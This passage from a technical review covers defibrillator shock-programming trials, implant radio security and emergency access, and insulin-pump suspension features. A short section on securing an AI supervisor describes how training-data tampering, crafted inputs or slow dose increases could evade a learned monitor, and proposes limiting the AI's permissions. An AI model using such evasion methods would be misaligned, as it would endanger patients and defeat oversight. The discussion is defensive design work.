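The rate of inappropriate shocks depends heavily on the device's settings and the patients. *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks* followed 1,544 patients and found that 18% had received at least one within five years. In APPRAISE ATP, which used longer delays before treatment, the figure was 4% to 6%. The rate is still much higher in children. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 2026 series, estimates that about a third of those with a secondary-prevention device had an inappropriate shock within five years.

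Researchers disagree about whether inappropriate shocks shorten life. The study of 1,544 patients found that the death rate was 60% higher after one inappropriate shock (a hazard ratio of 1.6) and 3.7 times as high after five (a hazard ratio of 3.7). The shocks may injure the heart muscle. But a failing heart is also more prone to atrial fibrillation, which can trigger shocks, so the patients who received them may already have been more likely to die.

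Powell, Saxon and colleagues (2013), in *Survival after shock therapy in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator and cardiac resynchronization therapy-defibrillator recipients*, tried to separate the two explanations by sorting first shocks by what triggered them. Some were triggered by electrical noise, which can come from a faulty lead and has little to do with how sick the heart is. If shocks themselves shortened lives, patients who received these shocks should also have died sooner, but they did not. According to Stanford Health Care's summary of the study, the hazard ratio for death was 0.91 after noise shocks and 0.97 after shocks for harmless fast rhythms, compared with patients who had no shock. Mortality was higher, however, after shocks for atrial fibrillation and for ventricular arrhythmias.

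A later analysis of 5,516 patients from five trials had similar results. The American College of Cardiology's *Survival After ICD Shocks* (2021) reports that treatment for very fast ventricular rhythms was associated with higher mortality, and The Hospitalist reports that inappropriate shocks carried no added risk of death. The underlying disease therefore probably explains most of the association between shocks and death. However, noise shocks may still affect mortality even though no difference was found, and neither analysis could randomise who was shocked.

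### Waiting longer: MADIT-RIT and ADVANCE III

Doctors used to program defibrillators to treat early and at fairly low heart rates. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they accepted more inappropriate shocks because they thought only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death. PREPARE gave the first strong sign that they were wrong. Its 700 patients had devices that waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 before treating, and 9% received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of a control group, as *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports. The controls came from earlier trials, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

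MADIT-RIT, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, put the question to a randomised test. It assigned 1,500 primary-prevention patients to three groups, whose devices waited for different times before starting treatment:

| Group | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
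| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Both new settings cut inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters compared with conventional programming. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports hazard ratios of 0.21 for inappropriate treatment and 0.45 for death in the high-rate group. In the delayed group, the ratios were 0.24 and 0.56, but the reduction in deaths was not quite statistically significant.

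"Appropriate" treatment also became less frequent, without any increase in adverse outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower ventricular tachycardias end by themselves. It calls the mortality result "hypothesis generating" and suggests that pacing, as well as shocks, might be harmful. That caution was sensible, because avoided treatments could explain a hazard ratio of 0.45 only if such treatments had caused more than half of the deaths in the conventional group, far more than the studies of inappropriate shocks would predict. Chance may well have exaggerated the effect.

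*Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues, 2013) reports the ADVANCE III trial, which changed only the number of beats required for detection. The trial randomly assigned 1,902 patients to detection after 18 of 24 short intervals or after 30 of 40. The devices counted beats at 188 per minute or faster. At 188 per minute, 18 beats take 5.8 seconds and 30 take 9.6, so the longer setting delayed detection by less than four seconds.

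That small delay reduced treatments of all kinds from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years. First inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1, a rate ratio of 0.55. The reduction in shocks overall was not quite statistically significant. *Efficacy of long detection interval implantable cardioverter defibrillator settings* reports a separate analysis of patients who had already survived an arrhythmia, the group in which doctors would be most reluctant to wait. Appropriate shocks became less frequent there too, with a rate ratio of 0.64, because the extra beats gave real arrhythmias time to stop.

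Mortality was 5.5 deaths per 100 patient-years with longer detection and 6.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result doesn't settle whether inappropriate shocks increase mortality. Even if such a shock raised the death rate by 60%, sparing 6.5 patients in every 100 from one would prevent only about 0.2 deaths per 100 patient-years, which a trial of this size could not detect. The case for waiting is that it avoids treatments, and this holds whether or not it also saves lives.

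### Pacing before the shock: PainFREE Rx II and APPRAISE ATP

Doctors already used pacing for slower ventricular tachycardias but often went straight to a shock for fast ones because they feared losing time. PainFREE Rx II, published as *Prospective randomized multicenter trial of empirical antitachycardia pacing versus shocks* (2004), compared the two approaches in 634 patients, for rhythms between 188 and 250 beats per minute. One burst of eight pulses ended 229 of 284 fast episodes (81%, or 72% after adjustment). Pacing did not lead to more fainting, acceleration of the rhythm or sudden death than shocks, and quality of life improved more in the pacing group.

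The devices in this trial acted after 18 fast beats, so they treated some arrhythmias that were about to stop on their own. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that 34% of fast episodes in the shock group ended while the capacitor was charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. If the same share of paced episodes would have ended without treatment, then 34 points of the adjusted 72% were not due to pacing. Pacing would have stopped 38 of the remaining 66 episodes in every 100, or about 58%. This correction is rough because pacing and charging don't take exactly the same time.

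Twenty years later, APPRAISE ATP repeated the comparison with modern delays. Schuger, Joung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients*, randomly assigned 2,595 primary-prevention patients to one pacing burst followed by a shock if needed, or to a shock alone. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024), pacing stopped 54% of the tachycardias. This is close to the corrected figure from the older trial.

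Over an average of 38 months, 129 patients in the pacing group had a first shock, compared with 178 in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.72, but few patients in either group needed treatment, so the absolute benefit was small. Pacing would have to be switched on in about 100 patients for a year to prevent one first shock. Part of the benefit may come from waiting, because the pacing burst delayed any shock by three seconds and the control group had no matching pause.

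The total shock rates, 12.3 and 14.9 per 100 patient-years, did not differ significantly. A first-shock measure gives each patient equal weight, while the total depends mostly on the few who have many episodes. The milder treatment therefore delayed the first shock without clearly reducing shocks for the worst-affected patients. Claudio Schuger, who led the trial, told Healio in *Burst of antitachycardia pacing prior to ICD shock lowers risk* (2024) that pacing did not reduce the burden for people who used their device often.

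Electrical storms, in which dangerous arrhythmias recur in a cluster, were more than twice as frequent in the pacing group, at 5.3 per 100 patients against 2.3. The pacing group also had more deaths, 196 against 175, but the difference could be due to chance. Boston Scientific notes that doctors could reprogram a device after its first shock, which may have affected the number of storms. The company funded the trial and sells a defibrillator implanted under the skin that cannot deliver this pacing, so it has a commercial interest in a modest result for pacing. However, the trial was double-blind, and an independent committee classified the arrhythmias.

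Other devices have produced different success rates. Pacing ended 69% of episodes in the 2026 registry of extravascular defibrillators but 46% in the PRAETORIAN trial, according to *Modular heart rhythm management*. These rates are hard to compare unless the devices waited equally long, because the earlier a device paces, the more often it will appear to have stopped an arrhythmia that was ending anyway. The same problem affects a newer Biotronik feature that starts pacing earlier, after 12 fast beats out of 16, which *Early is on time* examines in remote monitoring data.

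### Fainting, acceleration and missed arrhythmias

Longer delays leave some patients without enough blood flow to the brain. With longer detection in ADVANCE III, 3.1 patients per 100 fainted each year because of an arrhythmia, compared with 1.9 under the standard setting. The difference was not significant, but this is weak reassurance because the data were compatible with anything from a 24% reduction to more than a threefold increase. Someone who faints while driving or on a staircase can be seriously injured even if the shock then works. The APPRAISE ATP results are more encouraging, since Schuger reported less fainting than in earlier trials despite a twelve-second wait.

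Pacing can also accelerate the tachycardia, as it did in 3.7% of cases in APPRAISE ATP, or about once for every fifteen arrhythmias it stopped. An accelerated rhythm may need an immediate shock, which the device can't deliver until its capacitor has charged. Some devices reduce this risk by pacing while they charge, so trying the milder treatment first adds little or no delay. Direct injury from the pulses seems less of a concern. *Myocardial Minimal Damage After Rapid Ventricular Pacing* randomly assigned 150 patients to receive either two pacing bursts or none during implantation, and found no significant difference in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

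A high rate threshold creates a different risk, because the device never treats a dangerous rhythm that stays below it. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 primary-prevention patients whose devices treated nothing below 220 beats per minute. Symptomatic arrhythmias in the untreated range from 170 to 220 were rare, at 1.9%, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the setting. The evidence is limited because the registry had no control group, and it can't readily be extended to secondary-prevention patients, who may have slower tachycardias.

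Fibrillation that a device fails to detect is harder to study because it is rare and a trial may record it only as a death. The randomised trials counted deaths from all causes, so a large increase in deaths would probably have shown up, but they were too small to exclude a few extra deaths per thousand patients. Their results support delaying treatment only at the heart rates and for the lengths of time tested.

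### Machine-learning rhythm discrimination

Machine learning is well suited to classifying heart rhythms because the signals are short and archives hold many labelled examples. Recent work has mostly focused on systems outside the implant. *Explainable Parallel CNN-LSTM Model for Differentiating Ventricular Tachycardia from Supraventricular Tachycardia* (2025) presents a neural network for telling apart two rhythms that both cardiologists and defibrillators can confuse. The network is meant to assist cardiologists and analyses recorded 12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), the standard hospital test with electrodes on the chest and limbs. Good results on these recordings would not carry over directly to an implant, which senses the heart from very few positions and must act without a cardiologist.

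Public-access defibrillators are a closer match because their software does decide whether to allow a shock. *Machine learning innovations in CPR* explains that chest compressions distort the ECG so badly that rescuers normally have to stop while the device analyses the rhythm. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) aims to remove that pause without adding a sensor. It draws on public ECG archives and on earlier research into "selective classification", in which a model can withhold a classification when its confidence is low. This would suit a tiered design, because an uncertain result could trigger another measurement.

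A model tested on stored recordings can score well by picking up one person's peculiarities if that person's heartbeats appear in both the training and the test data. To work in an implant, a model also has to run for years on a small battery. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) assesses whether published classifiers were evaluated fairly and whether they suit small hardware. No published trial appears to have let a learned model make the shock decision in an implanted defibrillator.

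A perfect classifier would prevent shocks for atrial fibrillation, but a device that acted on its label at once would still needlessly treat a ventricular tachycardia that was going to stop in five seconds. To predict which arrhythmias will stop, a model needs examples of untreated ones, because once a device has paced or shocked, its recording can't show what would have happened without treatment. Devices with longer waiting periods produce more of these examples, so any such model would depend on data from earlier, simpler devices that waited before treating.

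Adapting to the patient doesn't require machine learning either. A pacing algorithm called iATP uses the heart's response to one burst of pacing to design the next. *The efficacy and safety of intrinsic antitachycardia pacing* (Onuki, Nagashima and colleagues, 2025) compared iATP with ordinary pacing using the records of treated patients. However, only 23 of the 128 patients had the new algorithm, and they had healthier kidneys than the rest, so the comparison can't establish much.

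### What carries over to other devices

Reconfirmation is the feature most transferable to other devices. Whenever a drastic step takes time to prepare, the device can keep measuring without delaying the step, and cancel it if the hazard passes. An insulin system could do the same before it ends automatic control or partway through a large dose, although it could cancel only the insulin it had not yet delivered.

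PainFREE Rx II compared pacing with an immediate shock, which made pacing look more effective than it was, because some arrhythmias were about to end on their own. A fair test of a milder intervention, such as a temporary dose cap, would therefore include a group in which the system only waited and measured again. It would also count every severe intervention over months, since delaying the first one may not reduce the total.

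Waiting works in a defibrillator because many ventricular tachycardias are brief. Some faults in other devices are also brief, such as a false glucose reading that ends when the patient rolls off the sensor. But a broken lead or an intruder with a stolen password will still be there after the delay, and may have done more damage by then. So before choosing a delay for each kind of hazard, a designer needs to know how often it ends on its own.

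Defibrillators and insulin pumps differ most in how much time they have. A defibrillator can collect 30 heartbeats in under ten seconds and goes from detection to shock in less than half a minute. An insulin system that takes a reading every five minutes needs two and a half hours for 30 readings. In the simulated faults described earlier, dangerous glucose levels took about three hours to develop in one simulator, so the pump can take roughly the same number of measurements as the defibrillator despite having far more time. The extra hours do allow a different kind of evidence, such as a finger-prick test or an answer from the patient. A defibrillator's software has to act before anyone could telephone a doctor, and the patient may already be unconscious.

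## Re-authentication and restricted access during a suspected attack

Doctors adjust an implant by radio, using an external device called a programmer. An intruder with suitable equipment could try to do the same, so the implant needs a way to block unauthorized users. But an emergency doctor may also lack authorization, and may need access to the implant within minutes when the patient cannot speak.

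*e-SAFE* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites researchers who attacked a commercial defibrillator and an insulin pump by radio and could have changed the prescribed treatment. Former US Vice President Dick Cheney had his defibrillator's wireless connection disabled for fear of such an attack, according to *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2019). Disabling the connection blocks intruders, but it also prevents doctors from accessing the device wirelessly.

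Implants have little power to spare for security. Replacing the battery usually means surgery, and Chi and colleagues put radio communication at about 70% of an implant's power consumption. A flood of bogus requests could therefore shorten the implant's life even if it refused them all.

### Failing open and failing closed

An identity check can fail for innocent reasons, such as a lost card, a server outage or a doctor without an account. A device fails open if it accepts commands anyway, and fails closed if it refuses them. Both terms describe only access to the device, so a defibrillator that has failed closed still shocks dangerous rhythms, using its existing settings.

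Suppose a tourist with an implanted defibrillator arrives unconscious at a hospital abroad. A damaged lead is producing electrical noise, and the device has shocked him several times unnecessarily. The doctor has a compatible programmer but no credentials that the implant accepts. If the implant fails closed, she cannot turn off the shocks by radio. If it fails open, she can, but so can anyone else with a compatible programmer, because the implant cannot detect whether it is in a hospital.

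Existing defibrillators offer a partial solution, a switch that responds to a strong magnet. On most models, holding a magnet over the implant suspends shocks until someone removes it. Any doctor in any country can do this, but the switch controls only that function, so the doctor still cannot read the implant's records or change its pacing rate.

The magnet works only at close range, and many researchers have built on this requirement, which Fu and colleagues call the touch-to-access principle. The reasoning is that an attacker who can touch the victim could harm him directly, so physical contact is enough to justify access. When authentication fails, the implant can then admit people at the bedside and block everyone else. This reasoning is incomplete, because some attackers would prefer a changed setting, whose harm could come days later and leave no wound, to direct violence.

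Physical contact with the patient is also hard to prove. In some designs, the implant and the programmer each measure the patient's heartbeat and derive a shared key from it, assuming that this requires touching the skin. Chi and colleagues cite research in which a video of someone's face was enough to infer the heart signal. Designers who want an emergency route therefore need to find evidence that nobody can produce from a distance.

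The scenario also affects which tier re-authentication belongs in. It ranks as a mild step because a patient who is awake with his phone in his hand can prove his identity again in a few seconds, but it amounts to a lockout for the unconscious tourist, who cannot respond.

### An alert that runs on the intruder's power

In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues proposed ways to defend implants without using battery power. A small circuit runs on energy from the incoming radio signal. In the simplest version, the circuit drives a tiny speaker that sounds when someone tries to communicate with the implant. The researchers tested a prototype in a bag of bacon and ground beef, a stand-in for human tissue.

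The alert does not restrict access, so it cannot delay the emergency doctor. It relies on the patient to notice the sound and move away or call for help, so it does not protect someone who is asleep, deaf or unconscious. It would also sound at every routine check-up, so patients would learn what it means but might start to ignore it.

The same group designed an identity check that runs on harvested power. The implant sends its identity and a random number, and the programmer must use a secret key to compute the right answer. The implant doesn't use its battery until the check succeeds, so bogus requests cannot drain it. As Chi and colleagues describe it, every programmer would carry a master key that it could use to compute any implant's key. The doctor abroad could then gain access if her programmer had the master key. Chi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect all manufacturers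 to share one. A shared key would also be dangerous, because a single stolen programmer could expose every patient.

### Devices worn outside the body

Also in 2008, Tamara Denning, Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno suggested the *Cloaker*, a device that the patient wears to control which programmers can access the implant. While the patient wears it, the Cloaker checks each programmer's credentials, and the implant ignores any programmer that the Cloaker has not approved. Without the Cloaker, the implant accepts all programmers, so an emergency doctor only has to take it off to gain access. The Cloaker's larger battery can also support stronger cryptography than the implant's.

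The Cloaker fails open by design, so its security depends on how the implant detects the Cloaker's absence. Chi and colleagues object that an attacker could jam the Cloaker's radio signal, and the implant would treat the lost signal as an emergency. Requiring a longer loss of signal before opening access would make jamming harder, but an emergency doctor would also have to wait longer. Patients may also forget to put the Cloaker on.

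Shyamnath Gollakota and colleagues (2011) avoided part of this problem with a worn *shield* that needs no change to the implant. The shield transmits a jamming signal while it receives, and subtracts that signal to read the implant's messages, while an eavesdropper hears noise. It also jams commands that anyone else sends directly to the implant, and relays commands that authorised programmers send to the shield over an encrypted link.

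The group tested the shield on commercial cardiac implants, though not in patients. Eavesdroppers got about half of the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing, while the shield lost only about 0.2% of the messages. A strong enough transmitter can still overpower the jamming, and the shield can then only warn the patient. Removing the shield restores ordinary access, so anyone can access an implant that has no identity check of its own.

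Both devices rely on the emergency doctor recognizing them. A responder who mistakes the shield for a fitness tracker may not understand for several minutes why the programmer does not work.

### Phones and cards with an emergency route

Chi and colleagues replace the special device with the patient's smartphone. The phone receives the programmer's request with a certificate that identifies the doctor. It sends the programmer one secret, encrypted so that only that doctor's key can open it. It sends a second secret to the doctor's phone by text message or email. The doctor types the second secret into the programmer, which combines the two secrets into a key. An intruder would need both the doctor's stored credentials and her phone.

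Reading data and changing treatment follow separate procedures. To change a setting, the doctor has to sign the command digitally. The patient's phone checks the signature and stores it with the data the doctor based the decision on, and only then lets the implant make the change. In a later dispute, the patient has evidence of who ordered which change.

If the patient is unconscious, the responder uses the patient's finger to unlock his phone and has it send the second secret to her own phone. This is another form of touch-to-access, and the signed record gives some protection against abuse. But the rest of the procedure appears to stay the same, so the doctor abroad would still need a certificate from an issuer that the patient's phone trusts. She would also need a charged phone and a working message service, and the fingerprint might not unlock the patient's phone, since many phones require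 a passcode after a restart. Chi and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of an unconscious patient whose phone is missing.

Fu and colleagues use smart cards instead. The implant shares one master key with the patient's card and another with a hospital server. Both sides derive fresh temporary keys from each session's number. The implant issues a challenge, the card and the server each compute part of the answer, and the programmer combines the parts. The implant grants access only if the result matches its own calculation and arrives in time. After a failed attempt it returns to listening, so an attacker cannot lock out the doctor by guessing wrongly.

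The server also identifies the doctor by her own card and checks what she is allowed to do. It might let every doctor on the case read the data but only the chief physician change the settings. A simple proof of contact could not restrict each person's access in this way.

The patient's home server cannot authenticate a doctor abroad and may be unreachable. During routine visits, it therefore stores some of its future temporary keys on the patient's card, encrypted with a code derived from an image of the patient's iris, so a thief with only the card cannot use them. To decrypt the keys, an emergency doctor needs the card and an iris camera, but no internet connection.

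Each key stored on the card works for only one numbered session, and routine visits use up those sessions. If the card holds keys for the next five sessions and the patient has five check-ups, it has no valid key left for an emergency. Fu and colleagues note that the patient can ask the server for more keys, but he has to remember to do it. An expiry warning at each check-up would be easy to add.

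Both groups used a small sensor computer in place of an implant, because manufacturers do not open their devices to researchers. On that hardware, the cryptographic work for changing a setting in e-SAFE took about 5 milliseconds and pairing a new phone took about 99 milliseconds, so the implant could probably handle the computation. It matters much more to the tourist whether a hurried responder could find the phone or card and complete the procedure, and neither experiment tested this.

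### Monitors that look for unusual commands

Identity checks fail if the intruder has stolen valid credentials, but a monitor can still check what the commands do. MedMon, an external device that Meng Zhang, Anand Raghunathan and Niraj Jha described in 2013, monitors all radio traffic to and from a medical device. It checks physical properties of the signal, such as its strength, which may reveal that the sender is in the wrong place. It also checks whether the command fits the usual pattern. If something looks wrong, MedMon can warn the patient or jam the message before it reaches the medical device.

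The researchers built a prototype for an insulin delivery system and reported that it detected nearly all naive attacks and a large share of more sophisticated ones. Xiali Hei and colleagues (2013) reported that a related method, which learns a patient's normal insulin doses from the pump's records, detected single overdoses with a success rate of up to 98%. The records covered up to six months and came from several patients' real pumps, but the attacks were artificial. KnowSafe's attack detector, described earlier, caught every attack in simulation when its threshold was low enough.

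None of these results establishes how often a monitor would block legitimate treatment in daily use. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, and emergencies make this problem worse. The doctor treating the tourist looks like an attacker by almost any statistical measure, because she is using an unknown programmer in a new country, perhaps at three in the morning, to make a drastic change.

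An average error rate can hide how often a monitor blocks doctors in emergencies. Suppose that of 10,000 programming sessions, 9,900 are routine, 99 are emergencies and one is an attack. A monitor flags the attack, 1% of the routine sessions and 90% of the emergencies. It raises about 188 false alarms in 9,999 legitimate sessions, a rate of just under 2%, which would look acceptable. But if the monitor jams every session it flags, it locks doctors out in 90% of emergencies. Developers should therefore report error rates for emergency sessions separately, and use the monitor to warn rather than block when there is no other evidence of an attack.

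The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Trigger | What it restricts | How an emergency doctor gets in | Cost of a needless activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-free alert | Any radio request | Nothing | No extra step | An unnecessary sound |
| Cloaker | An unapproved programmer, while worn | All access by that programmer | Removes the device | Time lost finding it |
| Shield | A message sent directly to the implant | That message | Removes the device | A blocked command |
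| MedMon | An unusual signal or command | Nothing, or that message | Switches the monitor off | A needless warning or a blocked dose |
| e-SAFE | Every request | All access until the phone approves | Uses the patient's phone and finger | A delay, or a lockout if the phone is missing |
| Card scheme | Every request | All access until card and server agree | Uses the patient's card and iris | A delay, or a lockout if the card is missing |

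### What the FDA recommends

The current American guidance is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued in February 2026. It differs little in substance from the June 2025 version it replaced. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency updated the references to its quality regulations. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA used a procedure meant for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

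The recommendations are not binding, but the law imposes some of the duties behind them. A manufacturer seeking approval for a "cyber device" must submit a plan for handling newly discovered weaknesses and a list of the software components. The FDA counts a device with a Bluetooth or magnetic data link as able to connect to the internet, so most modern implants probably qualify as cyber devices.

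The FDA recommends strong cryptographic authentication, with repeated checks at a frequency that matches the risk. A device and a remote server should prove their identities to each other in every session, even over a connection they already trust, and sessions should have a time limit. Where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, the agency also recommends requiring a physical signal of intent, such as pressing a switch. An insulin pump can easily have a switch, but an implant cannot, so a very short-range radio link can serve a similar purpose there.

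The guidance also tells manufacturers to "deny by default", which means refusing everything that the device does not expressly permit. On its own, this would mean failing closed, but the FDA also lists availability among its security objectives, so locking out a legitimate doctor is a security failure as well as a clinical one. A manufacturer can meet both aims by expressly permitting an emergency route, but none of the recommendations on authentication, authorisation or resilience mentions one. The agency only asks manufacturers to consider how the device should respond when authentication fails. Its advice on recovery has the same gap. It recommends that an authenticated, authorised user be able to return the device to a trusted default configuration, but the doctor abroad is neither authenticated nor authorised.

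The FDA's guidance is more helpful on graded responses. It says designers should weigh the benefits and risks of having a device change its normal function in response to a security event. Essential functions should keep working even if an intruder has compromised part of the device, and manufacturers should specify how well each component works when it loses contact with the rest for a long time. A supervisor that suspects an attack could therefore cut the radio link and leave the treatment running, if the treatment does not depend on the link.

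According to the FDA, nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from historical data or models, so it asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. The threshold formula given earlier needs that likelihood, but designers can still calculate the threshold without it and judge whether the evidence could plausibly make an attack that probable. If a needless request to press a button does a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents, the request is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 1%. If a needless lockout does as much harm as a justified one prevents, the threshold is 50%, and one unusual command is unlikely to justify a lockout.

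### Securing an AI supervisor

The FDA says its security objectives may apply to devices containing AI, and much of its detailed advice applies to them too. For example, a manufacturer can sign a new model file like any other software update, and the device can reject any file without a valid signature. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also describes threats specific to learned models, such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs that a model will misclassify.

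In a closed-loop device, false sensor data can be as dangerous as a false command. The FDA says the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump needs protection. Authentication can show that a reading came from the patient's own sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is correct. The agency therefore also recommends checking that incoming values fall within safe limits.

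If a supervisor keeps learning a patient's habits, someone with stolen credentials could raise the doses slightly each week, and the model might classify each increase as normal. A fixed dose limit does not shift with these increases, but it may be too high to catch the early ones.

Thousands of devices may run the same model, so a faulty or malicious update could restrict access to all of them on the same day. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once. Its example is bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient. Releasing a new model to a small group of devices first would limit the damage.

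An attacker may aim to make the supervisor itself impose a lockout. The FDA recommends giving each user and system function only the access it needs for its task, and a designer could apply the same rule to the AI. The AI could have permission to request a second proof of identity or delay a suspicious settings change for a few minutes, but not to close the emergency route. Conventional code would control that route and open it only on evidence of physical contact. A mistaken or manipulated AI could then delay the tourist's doctor but not lock her out.

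## Restricted delivery in insulin and opioid pumps

An insulin pump delivers a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses for meals, called boluses. Since 2009, Medtronic has sold a pump outside the United States that stops delivery when the glucose reading falls too low. Later pumps can stop earlier, when low glucose is forecast, or switch to a cautious fixed rate when the sensor fails. Some hospital pumps for opioid painkillers can stop when the patient's breathing weakens. These pumps follow conventional algorithms, unlike the learned insulin monitors described earlier. But patients have used these pumps for years, and their record includes harm that simulations did not predict.

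### Stopping at a low reading: ASPIRE In-Home

Under the oldest rule, the pump sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin if the glucose sensor reads 70 milligrams per decilitre or less. The patient can restart delivery at once. If nobody responds, the pump restarts delivery by itself after two hours.

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues tested this rule in the ASPIRE In-Home trial, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013). They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 16 to 70, to a pump with the feature or a similar pump without it. All wore a glucose sensor and had already had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. Those with the feature kept it on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. for three months.

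Patients whose pumps used the rule had 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose a week, compared with 2.2 in the control group. The rule acts only once glucose is already low, so it should limit deep lows more than it prevents mild ones. Night-time readings between 60 and 70 were 27% less common than in the control group, and those below 50 were 57% less common, which fits this expectation.

Four patients in the control group and none in the other group had a severe episode, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help. Four events are too few to prove much, and the feature might not have prevented all of them. In one of the four, the sensor never read below 76, so a pump set to stop at 70 would have kept delivering insulin. A threshold of 90, the highest the trial allowed, would have caught this episode but caused more needless stops.

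The trial's main safety measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over two to three months. Its change differed by only 0.05 percentage points between the groups, and no patient had ketoacidosis. But stopping insulin did raise glucose in the short term. Four hours after the start of a night-time low, average glucose was 162 in the group with the feature and 140 in the control group.

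About a fifth of the night-time stops lasted the full two hours, which works out at roughly one such night a week per patient. Bergenstal and colleagues had usable readings for 1,438 of these stops:

| Time | Average glucose | Below 70 | Above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the pump restarted | 93 | 33% | 2% |
| Two hours later | 169 | 4% | 26% |

Glucose kept rising after the restart because new insulin takes time to work. Some patients may also have eaten sugar, but the researchers could not check this. A third of patients still had low glucose when the pump restarted, yet few did two hours later. Restarting the pump after a fixed time, whatever the glucose reading, thus seems to have done little harm.

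The same sensor triggered the stops and measured their effect, which weakens all of these results. Its readings differed from blood glucose by 13.6% on average. The main analysis left out lows that followed an implausibly fast change in the reading. This is reasonable for counting real lows, but it excludes some false ones that a pump would still have acted on. Medtronic paid for the trial, and its staff helped to analyse the data.

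### Stopping on a forecast: PROLOG

Insulin keeps lowering glucose after a pump delivers it, so a pump that stops delivery only when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL acts late. Tandem's Basal-IQ feature therefore fits a straight line through the last four glucose readings and extends it by 30 minutes. The pump stops basal insulin if the line falls below 80 mg/dL or if glucose is already below 70 mg/dL.

Suppose the readings, taken five minutes apart, are 125, 118, 111 and 104. They are falling by 7 at each step, so the forecast for 30 minutes later is 104 − (6 × 7) = 62, and the pump stops. If the readings kept falling at that rate, a pump that stopped only when the current reading was below 70 would run for another 25 minutes.

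Basal-IQ also resumes delivery automatically when glucose readings start to rise, and it can withhold insulin for at most two hours in any two and a half hours. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G has a similar function. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, it stops insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reaches a preset limit and restarts it when levels recover, so that glucose doesn't rebound too high.

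Gregory Forlenza and colleagues tested Basal-IQ in the PROLOG trial, published in 2018. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, used a pump and sensor for three weeks with the feature and three weeks without it, in random order. The median share of readings below 70 was 2.6% with the feature and 3.2% without, a difference of roughly ten minutes a day. Average glucose was 159 in both periods, and the share of readings above 180 was 32% with the feature and 33% without.

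Forecasting therefore reduced lows in PROLOG without a measurable increase in highs, although the pumps withheld basal insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day. In ASPIRE In-Home, patients averaged about two 25-minute stops a day, or roughly 53 minutes in total. The two trials had different patients and sensors, but the comparison suggests that total stopping time is a poor guide to harm. Many short stops that end when glucose starts to rise probably do less harm than a single two-hour stop. However, PROLOG was too short and too small to provide evidence about a complication as rare as ketoacidosis.

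### Dose caps and the safe basal rate

Suspending insulin delivery can only prevent low glucose. A hybrid closed-loop system, in which the patient must still announce meals, also raises the insulin dose when glucose is high. A falsely high reading can therefore cause an overdose.

Tandem's hybrid system, Control-IQ, limits each automatic correction dose to 60% of the amount it calculates would bring glucose back to 110 mg/dL. It gives no more than 6 units at a time and no more than one correction dose an hour.

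In a hypothetical case, forecast glucose is 230, no earlier insulin is still working, and one unit lowers glucose by 40. A full correction to 110 would take 3 units, but under the 60% rule the system gives 1.8. If the sensor is right, glucose falls to 158, and the system can give more an hour later. If the sensor reads 80 too high and the true value is 150, the full dose would lower glucose to 30, which could be fatal, while the capped dose would lower it to 78. The cap protects the patient even if nobody detects the sensor fault, but it slows the correction when the sensor is right.

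If sensor readings stop or look unreliable, the MiniMed 670G switches to *Safe Basal*, a fixed rate of background insulin that it calculates from the patient's recent insulin use and risk of low glucose. After 90 minutes without usable data, the pump leaves automatic mode and delivers the basal rates that the patient and her doctor have programmed.

Even a short gap in glucose data can cause errors in a controller that keeps adjusting doses. An FDA recall record covers 85 Tandem pumps whose Control-IQ+ software could misjudge the glucose trend across such a gap. Its instructions are for users to turn the automation off and keep using the pump at its programmed rates, which continues insulin delivery without the automatic adjustments.

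| Restriction | Trigger | Insulin delivery | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold suspension | Reading of 70 or less | Stops | Patient responds, or two hours pass |
| Basal-IQ | Forecast below 80, or reading below 70 | Basal insulin stops | Readings rise, or the time limit expires |
| Control-IQ dose cap | Every automatic correction | 60% of the calculated dose, up to 6 units | Another dose is possible after an hour |
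| Safe Basal on the 670G | Missing or doubtful readings | Fixed, cautious rate | Good readings return, or 90 minutes pass |

### Why patients left automatic mode

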